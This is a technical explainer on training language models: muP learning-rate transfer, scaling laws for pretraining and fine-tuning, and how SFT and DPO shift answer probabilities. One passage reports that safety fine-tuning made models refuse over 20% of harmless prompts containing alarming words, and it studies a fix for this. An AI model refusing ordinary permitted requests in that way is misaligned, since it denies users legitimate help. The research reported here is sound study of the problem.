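Suppose a developer makes the model m times wider and divides η by m, as muP requires. With *standard* weight decay, λ stays the same and long-run relative updates shrink by a factor of √m. With *independent* weight decay, the developer also multiplies λ by m, and relative updates eventually reach the same size as in the narrower model. In the earlier example, going from width 256 to 4,096 cuts long-run relative updates to a quarter under standard decay. Under independent decay, λ rises from 0.1 to 1.6 and long-run relative updates are unchanged.

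The theory behind muP calls for the smaller relative updates because it assumes that the alignment of a layer's updates with its inputs, divided by the alignment of its existing weights with those inputs, is √m times larger in a wider layer. Yet the learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay, as several earlier studies had also found. This is because the measured ratio depended on width only at the start of training, as the theory predicts, and soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models, which from then on needed the same relative updates.

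Kosson and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to batch size. Each update averages contributions from many tokens. A token's own contribution is aligned with that token's input, but the others act as noise, which dominates when the batch has far more tokens than the layer has inputs. Their batches had about a million tokens and their layers at most 6,144 inputs. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens agree, which hides the effect. The weights' random initial values also decay away during training, leaving a sum of past updates about as well aligned with the inputs as the newest update.

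On this account, muP makes a wide model's updates smaller at the start of training, and independent weight decay gradually cancels the reduction, so the combination acts as extra warmup. To test this, the researchers removed muP's scaling and changed the warmup instead. A linear warmup lasting half the run did not restore learning-rate transfer. An additional warmup factor that grew exponentially could restore it, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The researchers still regard muP with independent weight decay as a sound recipe and dispute only the explanation for why it works.

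Lingle's earlier results fit this picture. Standard weight decay of 0.1 disrupted transfer from the smallest model, and leaving it out of the small models improved transfer. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some parametrizations transferred reliably without it, while others were unstable even with it. Seo and colleagues saw the loss change by at most 0.4% when they removed it, but their result is weak evidence because the test lasted only 2,000 steps, too short for weight decay to have much effect at their settings.

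A more promising reply is to keep muP's method and replace the faulty assumption. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, did this for nGPT, a Transformer that keeps its weights and activations at fixed norms and needs neither weight decay nor warmup. They measured partial alignment, between the two cases in the derivation above. The hidden-layer rate should then fall as n to the power −3/4, so a model 16 times wider needs a rate 8 times lower, where muP would make it 16 times lower. Learning rates transferred somewhat better under this rule than under muP. However, the exponent now comes from measurement, and a different architecture may need a different one.

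### Fitted learning rates and the embedding layer

The main alternative to muP is to find the best learning rate for several small models, fit a formula, and extrapolate, as the K2 Team did. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models. In these models a layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. From models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they obtained

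$$\eta^* = 38.46\;N^{-0.222}\;D^{-0.351},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times more parameters lowers the best rate by about 40%, and ten times more data lowers it by about 55%.

For muP, the learning rate and initialization were tuned on a 2-billion-parameter proxy. Target models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were then trained on 500 billion tokens, once with muP and once with the fitted learning rate. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final phase on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with muP.

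The result seriously challenges muP as a recipe, but less clearly challenges the width rule. The proxy trained on only 200 billion tokens, so the recipe also needed rules for training length and weight decay, and at 12 billion parameters it needed one for depth. A fault in any of these additional rules would have produced the same result.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that architectures have changed since 2021. Their models normalize queries and keys before comparing them, a technique called QK-norm. With QK-norm, attention scores did not grow with width under the standard parametrization. When they left the normalization out of the calculation, the instability that Yang and colleagues described came back. If this is right, newer architectures already solve part of the problem that muP addresses.

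To find which part of muP matters, Kalra and Barkeshli compared it with a standard parametrization that already lowers every learning rate in proportion to 1/width. muP still differs from this baseline in four ways: the learning rates of the embeddings and of the normalization layers, the size of the output layer's initial weights, and the divisor in attention. They tried all 16 combinations on models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about 1 billion parameters.

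To compare the combinations they fitted the final loss with

$$L(\nu;n) = L_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha} + \tfrac12\,C\,n^{\gamma}\,\big(\nu-\nu_\infty-B\,n^{-\beta}\big)^2 ,$$

where ν is the logarithm of the base learning rate. The second term is the loss due to limited width, and the third is the penalty for missing the best rate. The best rate itself drifts by Bn^(−β). The penalty for ignoring that drift, relative to the second term, scales as n^κ with κ = α − 2β + γ. A negative κ means that errors in the transferred rate matter less and less as models widen, which is close to the criterion for fast transfer.

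By this measure both parametrizations transferred robustly, but with the standard one the loss curves were noisier and the formula's error was about three times as large. Giving the embeddings a constant learning rate in the standard parametrization removed the instability and matched muP on every measure. Lowering the embedding rate to 1/n in muP brought the instability back. Lowering it partway through a muP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, with the largest increases from the earliest switches.

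This finding shows that a developer who already lowers the learning rate as 1/n can get most of the remaining benefit by exempting the embeddings, which in the example at width 4,096 means keeping their learning rate at 0.003 instead of lowering it to 0.00019. It doesn't show that the 1/n rule is unnecessary for hidden layers, because both sides of the comparison used it there. The configurations all used the same dataset, with one random seed each.

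Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, report that tuning the embedding learning rate separately brought no noticeable gain over a single global rate in their models. The two studies used different architectures and ranges of width, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Depth, training length and newer architectures

The original rules cover width. To extend them to depth, theorists scale down what each block of layers adds to the running representation h. In a network with L blocks,

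$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where α lies between ½ and 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the loss formula.) Depth-muP uses α = ½, which its proponents defend because it lets different layers learn different features. CompleteP uses α = 1, on the argument that for smaller values each layer's effect becomes linear in its weights as the network deepens. Shigida and colleagues describe the published evidence on α = ½ as contradictory, while transfer with α = 1 appears uncontested. They adopted α = 1.

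There is no comparable derivation of how the learning rate should change with training length, but the measurements agree. In nGPT, the best learning rate falls as the number of training tokens to the power −1/3, which matches an earlier result for ordinary Transformers and is close to the exponent of −0.351 that Zhou and colleagues fitted for mixture-of-experts models. Muon users may also have to tune the weight decay schedule. In a model with 932 million parameters, Apte reduced weight decay as the learning rate fell and reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps.

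In *µ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025) derived muP rules for mixture-of-experts models by treating the experts as hidden layers and the router as an output layer. The best learning rate then transferred across widths and moved only slightly when they added experts. It did not transfer when they split the experts into smaller, more numerous ones while keeping the computation constant. A simpler version with no special rule for the router worked equally well across widths, so the experiments don't confirm that part of the derivation.

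Hybrid models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry information along the text in a fixed-size state. The theory behind muP does not cover some operations in these layers, and other researchers had derived special rules for them. Seo and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed constant from width 256 to 2,048 under the original muP rules but drifted under the special rules. Yet the hybrids failed the usual check that muP is working, which is whether activations stay the same size as the width grows.

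They credit Adam, which evens out the very different gradient sizes in the two kinds of layer. Most of their searches used short runs and learning rates about a factor of three apart, so they would have missed small shifts in the best rate. Even so, the rule seems to work in places where its derivation does not apply. This is useful to practitioners, but it makes successful transfer weaker evidence for the theory.

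### What muP leaves out

Every result so far concerns pretraining or other training from random weights. Yang and colleagues wrote that the method generally does not apply to fine-tuning, because settings that control overfitting depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. They transferred only pretraining settings to BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter model, and then fine-tuned it by the usual procedure. It scored higher than the baseline on two language-understanding tasks, so the better pretraining settings still helped after fine-tuning.

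The derivation is also harder to apply to later stages, because it relies on the known size and alignment of random initial weights, and those stages start from trained weights. Two pretrained models of different widths also differ in what they can do, so in reinforcement learning they would generate different answers and train on different data. A rule for the later stages would spare developers searches on the full-size model, like the one for Olmo 3's SFT learning rate.

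Even within pretraining, developers have to find a good learning rate by experiment, because muP predicts only that a rate good at one width will be good at another. They may need to search again when the data change. A good rate here is one that gives a low pretraining loss, but the weight decay experiments in the first section showed that the model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best one to fine-tune.

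muP also does not predict what a model learns. Its derivation controls how much each layer's output changes, but the data determine the direction of that change. Two models with matched update sizes can therefore learn different skills or behaviour.

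## Scaling laws for pretraining and fine-tuning loss

Maximal-update parametrization helps developers choose a learning rate, while scaling laws let them predict the loss that training will reach. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or *compute* (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run). Developers train a series of small models, fit the formula's constants to the results, and use the formula to estimate the loss of a model they haven't trained yet.

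The standard form for pretraining is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next token. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents set how fast these terms shrink. With a = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the second term.

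Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made this form standard with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and obtained

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

DeepMind tested its findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 1.99. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most benchmarks.

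Gopher's ratio of parameters to data reflected the advice of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both by about the same factor. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), traced the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments, such as a warmup too long for the smallest models. Both recommendations are now mostly of historical interest, because developers train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

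The 2022 constants also turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the original figures and fitted the formula again:

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

| Fit | Model | E | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
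| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2024 | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The correction cuts Chinchilla's data term by more than half but barely changes the predicted losses. Experiments measure only the total loss, so a formula can predict it well and still divide it wrongly among the terms.

The division matters when a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND operations, and for a fixed budget the loss is lowest when aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give 0.028 for the first expression and 0.046 for the second, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. That contradicted the results of the other two methods in the same paper. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both expressions.

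### Forecasting a run

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with compute as the only input, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. The prediction was very close despite the large extrapolation, but OpenAI published it only after it had succeeded, so outsiders cannot tell how many other forecasts failed.

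Forecasting the whole loss curve is harder, because the curve depends on the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, one run gives the loss for every amount of data up to its end. Zhou and colleagues used this to search for good learning rates without running each one to full length. They trained each small model on about 120 billion tokens, fitted L(D) = L₀ + A·D^(−γ), and extrapolated to 500 billion.

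Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops faster. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added a term for this:

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2 .$$

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. S₂ measures how far the rate has fallen and for how long. Developers can fit the constants on one or two schedules, then estimate the loss curve for another.

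In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes, each for roughly the length that makes best use of its compute. They rescaled each model's loss curve by dividing the compute spent so far by the final compute, and the loss above a fitted floor by its final value. The rescaled curves fell onto a single curve. When the learning rate decayed during training, the differences between model sizes were smaller than the differences between runs of one model with different random seeds.

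The standard formula makes part of this result unsurprising. Let x be the fraction of the run completed. If every model gets its best amount of data, the condition aA/N^a = bB/D^b holds at the end of each run, and substituting it into the formula gives

$$\frac{L(x)-E}{L(1)-E} = \frac{b + a\,x^{-b}}{a+b}.$$

The formula no longer contains N, so the curve is the same for every model size. With the corrected constants, a model's reducible loss (the loss above E) a tenth of the way through its run is 1.64 times its final value. The real curve has a different shape because the formula describes finished runs, not intermediate points with a high learning rate. Qiu and colleagues used a separate model of the noise in gradient descent to explain the unusually close match.

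The collapse fails when settings such as the learning rate scale badly with model size, so it can serve as a diagnostic. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma and colleagues reproduced it in language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They used departures from the common curve to spot faults early in a run, and stopped unpromising runs before the end. A developer who uses the collapse this way still needs to train smaller models first with the same recipe.

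### Where the exponents come from

Scaling laws are *phenomenological*, meaning that they were fitted to measurements rather than derived from the training process. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws, which described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Fitting can establish that a is about 0.35 for one family of models, but not why it has that value or when it might change.

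Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give a geometric explanation for the power-law shape, one of several that can account for it. They assume that the data lie near a d-dimensional surface, and that the network divides this surface into about N cells and fits a linear function in each. Each cell is then about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a linear fit grows as the square of the width, so the squared error grows as the fourth power and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would require a surface of 11 or 12 dimensions, but it is difficult to measure the dimension of text independently.

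In other theories, the power law comes from the data. Deep linear networks learn strong features before weak ones. If feature strengths follow a power law, and a model of size N captures only the N strongest features, the loss from the missing features is another power law in N. Maloney, Roberts and Sully worked this out exactly for a simple regression model in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022).

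Michaud and colleagues replaced features with separate skills, which they called quanta, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Suppose text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model with room for n skills learns the most common n, and the rest add a loss proportional to n^(−α). If n is proportional to the number of parameters, then a = α. When data are the bottleneck, a model learns a skill only after enough examples of it, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and

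$$b = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This links the two exponents in a way that can be tested. For a = 0.34, the model predicts b = 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 in the 2022 fit. With the corrected constants, it predicts 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, and the model can't produce a b larger than a. So correcting the curve fitting turned a rough success for the theory into a failure, at least on this dataset. Exponents vary between datasets, so one comparison can't establish whether the theory is right.

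All of these accounts also depend on a number that nobody has measured directly in ordinary text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Cagnetta et al., 2026) instead starts from two properties of a body of text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its final value as n^(−γ).

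With D training tokens, random sampling noise in a measured correlation has a size of about D^(−1/2). The model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the noise, so it can make use of context only up to a distance n* at which n*^(−β) ≈ D^(−1/2). This distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). The loss from ignoring everything further away is proportional to n*^(−γ), and therefore

$$L - E \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

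The exponent contains no adjustable constants. It closely matched the measured exponents for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

This is the first derivation to give a realistic exponent for language models trained on natural text. It applies when data are the bottleneck, so it doesn't explain the exponent for model size, and it doesn't supply A, B or E. Both datasets are far smaller and more uniform than the mixture of web text, code and mathematics in a modern pretraining run. The derivation is also circular in practice, because measuring γ for long contexts takes a language model that has already been trained. Counting doesn't work because almost every long sequence of words is unique.

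### The acceleration of 2026

A scaling law describes one *recipe*, which consists of an architecture, an optimizer, a data mixture and rules for scaling them. Changing the recipe can change all five constants. Loss figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 show why this matters for longer-range forecasts.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI companies' safety standards and published the losses of OpenAI's *base models* (models that have only been pretrained). The post reports *log-perplexity*, another name for the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for later models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A fall from 0.91 to 0.80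 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from 40% to 45%.

Most of the recent improvement in loss came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to losses measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

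A fixed recipe with compute growing tenfold at regular intervals would produce the opposite pattern, with loss improving more slowly over time. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and the best split between parameters and data, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.18. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower it from 0.157 to 0.104, a drop of 0.053, and another factor of ten would lower it to 0.069, a drop of 0.035.

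The acceleration is compatible with the scaling law, which takes parameters and tokens as inputs, not dates. Compute may have jumped, the recipe may have improved, or both. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these possibilities. A forum user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once, which fits the long flat stretch in the data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. It also raises the possibility that a change of tokenizer affected the early figures, since loss per token depends on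 how the text is split.

Anthropic's figures suggest that part of the break is specific to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The companies used different test data, so their loss values are not comparable.

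A law fitted to OpenAI's models in 2024 could not have predicted the acceleration, whatever its cause, because that would have required knowing how much compute the company would use and what its researchers would discover. Discoveries can matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They compared benchmark scores because loss comparisons depend on the test text, and models trained on different datasets have an advantage on different texts. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 60,000 times less than Chinchilla, so the ratio between the two factors may not hold for large models.

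Even developers who test a new recipe themselves can draw the wrong conclusion from small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little or even do harm at small scale and become valuable only as compute grows. The scaling curves for two recipes can therefore cross. Developers can predict a crossing only if they fit a separate curve for each recipe, over a wide enough range of sizes to estimate the slopes.

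### How much pretraining is worth in fine-tuning

Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of later training stages. Kaplan makes this point about reinforcement learning, whose reward curves need separate scaling laws. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to pretraining because it keeps the next-token objective, and researchers have extended the same kind of scaling law to it.

Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much data pretraining is worth. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data were scarce, they found

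$$D_T = 1.9\times10^{4}\; D_F^{\,0.18}\; N^{\,0.38},$$

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and both amounts are in characters. For a model with 100 million parameters and one million characters of Python, pretraining is worth about 250 million more. With ten million characters to fine-tune on, it is worth about 380 million. The benefit goes from 250 times the fine-tuning data to 38 times, so pretraining matters most when there is little else to learn from.

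Larger models benefit more from pretraining. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, as much as using about 130 times more fine-tuning data would. But when fine-tuning data were plentiful, small pretrained models sometimes performed worse than the same models trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues called *ossification*. Their formula cannot represent ossification because D_T is always positive. It also has no term for the length of pretraining.

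*From Acceleration to Saturation* (Liew and Kato, 2025) includes the length of pretraining. It fits one law for the loss of models pretrained in two stages, with new data in the second, as a function of the number of tokens in each stage. The loss is a power law in second-stage tokens, with an exponent that decreases in proportion to the logarithm of first-stage tokens. A model with more pretraining therefore starts the second stage at a lower loss but improves more slowly. Because both stages use the same objective, the law is closer to describing mid-training than SFT on prompts and answers.

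The harm from extra pretraining described in the first section is a more extreme case. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version.

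Checkpoints from a single run also differ in how far the learning rate has decayed, which could explain some of the gap. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, with a complete learning rate schedule for each length. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with longer pretraining lost more performance. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Beyond some amount of pretraining, further pretraining raised the fine-tuned model's loss on ordinary text. Lower fine-tuning rates postponed this point but could also limit how well the model learned the new task.

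The scalar model of a deep linear network shows how this can happen. A feature of strength s has two weights, each equal to √s once the network has learned it. Adding independent noise of size ε to both weights changes their product by about ε√(2s), which costs about sε² in loss. Leaving the feature unlearned costs ½s². Learning it therefore does more harm than good, once the noise arrives, if

$$s < 2\varepsilon^2 .$$

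As pretraining continues, the model learns weaker and weaker features. Each one lowers the pretraining loss slightly and adds another pair of weights that later changes can disturb. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer linear networks. But fine-tuning is not random noise, and it is uncertain how much of the damage in OLMo-1B comes from this mechanism. The damage also depends on the size of the weight changes, so the threshold in tokens will differ between fine-tuning recipes.

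Developers can reduce this damage by mixing old data into the new. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune and colleagues fitted a law for how much the loss on pretraining text increases during fine-tuning. The increase grows as a power of the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks as a power of model size. Adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning mixture has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger, and a share as small as 1% prevented most of the forgetting. They measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text, so a model could fit the law and still lose a particular skill or change how it responds to users.

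## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization: how training on one answer changes others

A scaling law for fine-tuning predicts an average loss, but developers also need to know what happens to particular answers. For example, a model that learns to refuse a harmful request may start refusing harmless requests that look similar. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) give a formula for how one training step on one answer changes the probability of any other answer. They use it to explain why SFT can make some wrong answers more likely and why DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely.

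### Three factors

At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector ℓ of scores called *logits*, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose the model takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, on prompt x and a one-token answer y. Applying the chain rule gives the change in its predictions for another prompt x′:

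$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') = -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y) + O(\eta^2).$$

The left side has one entry for each possible token. The factors on the right are easiest to read from right to left.

**G** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x. For SFT it is π(· | x) − e_y, where e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for every other token. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The gradient approaches zero as the probability of y approaches 1.

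**K measures the similarity of the two prompts.** K(x′,x) = ∇_θ ℓ(x′) ∇_θ ℓ(x)ᵀ is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which is Jacot and colleagues' kernel computed from the network's current weights. It is a matrix with a row and a column for every token. K is large when the logits for both prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways, which can happen even if a person would consider the prompts unrelated.

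The matrix A(x′) = I − 1π(· | x′)ᵀ captures the effect of the softmax by turning changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each token's logit change. Since probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability increases only if its logit change is greater than this average.

In a longer answer, the context for each token is the prompt plus the earlier tokens, and the contributions of all the tokens add up. Because K now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, the formula also covers how training on one answer affects another answer to the same prompt.

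Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "4" for other images of 4s and for images of 9s, which look similar. It has little effect on dissimilar digits.

To get from one step to a whole run, they assume that K's relative sizes stay fairly stable, so that the examples a training example affects most early on are still the ones it affects most later. Lazy training requires a stronger assumption, that K itself stays constant. In the digit network, K changed considerably, but the ranking of the digits by similarity was mostly stable after the first few dozen passes through the data. Calculating K for language models would have taken too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, which was also fairly stable. That check is weaker, because they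 calculated the bound from the same changes in probability that the theory is meant to explain.

### What SFT does to answers outside the training set

Ren and Sutherland's main experiments used six models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared other answers, including the rejected answer, paraphrases, answers to different questions and scrambled words. They measured the log-probability of each of these answers every 25 training steps.

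| Answer to the prompt | Change during SFT |
|---|---|
| the preferred answer, used for training | rises throughout |
| the rejected answer, and paraphrases of the preferred one | rise slightly, then fall |
| an unrelated English sentence | rises slightly, then falls |
| the preferred answer with its words scrambled | falls throughout |
| the preferred answer to a different training question | rises throughout, but more slowly |

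The formula accounts for all five rows. Training on the preferred answer raises the probability of similar answers through K, while the softmax lowers the probability of everything else. As G shrinks, the upward effect weakens and the downward effect outweighs it. Scrambled text is so unlike the preferred answer that it gets almost none of the upward effect.

The last row is relevant to hallucination. The model never saw these answers paired with this prompt, but training on them in another context made them more likely here too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts or phrases from another. They call the explanation hypothetical, and the evidence is indirect. The misplaced answers remained far less likely than the right one, and the experiment did not count how often the models gave them.

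Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly for refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Lu and colleagues approximated K for the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. By this measure, the harmful prompts were very similar to the harmless ones with alarming words, and the similarity stayed fairly stable throughout training.

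They then reduced the similarity by adding a stage before the safety training that pushed the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. The model then refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of the safety benefit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although one of the five benchmarks for excessive refusal consists of the same 250 prompts that the added stage used.

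### The squeezing effect in DPO

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, the loss improves. The decomposition now has two parts:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\big[K(x',x^+)\,G^+ - K(x',x^-)\,G^-\big], \qquad G^{\pm} = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(\pi - e_{y^\pm}),$$

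where x⁺ and x⁻ are the contexts within the preferred and rejected answers, and z is the quantity in the DPO objective. The second part is ordinary SFT in reverse, and it can have a surprising effect.

For example, four possible tokens at a single position, A to D, might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Pushing D down with one step of size 5 on the logits, which stands in for many small steps, changes them by 5(π − e_D), or +3.0, +1.5, +0.45 and −4.95. Although D had almost no probability to give up, the other logits all rise, and A's rises the most because A was already the most likely token.

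| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After pushing A down instead | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down and C up | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

If C is the preferred answer, pushing down the rejected answer D has reduced C's probability by almost 90%. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. Five steps of size 1 move the probabilities even further, to about 0.97, 0.03, 0.004 and 0, because the push towards A grows with A's probability. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, Ren and Sutherland prove that the pushed token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. When one token already has most of the probability, all the others lose some. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces their toy cases.

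When training pushes A down instead, B takes most of the probability and C barely changes. The damage is therefore worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely. This is common in *off-policy* DPO, where people or other models wrote the answers. Answers sampled from the model itself usually start out more likely, which may be one reason *on-policy* DPO tends to work better.

The first two pushes isolate the negative half of the DPO update. The last row adds an equal push up on C in the same context. The terms containing π then cancel, leaving only a higher logit for C and a lower one for D, so C easily ends up with the highest probability. In real answers, the contexts are no longer the same after the first token where the answers differ, so the terms cancel only partly. How much squeezing remains depends on K, and Ren and Sutherland left that interaction to later work.

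Their DPO experiments agree with the squeezing account. In most runs, the probability of the preferred answer rose at first and then fell, more slowly than that of the rejected one. Paraphrases of both also became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position along the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, whereas the preferred answer's log-probability had risen only from −130 to −90 during SFT. More SFT before DPO made the later fall steeper, as the theory predicts, because SFT had already made the rejected answers less likely. Concentrating probability on a few tokens may also help explain why models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

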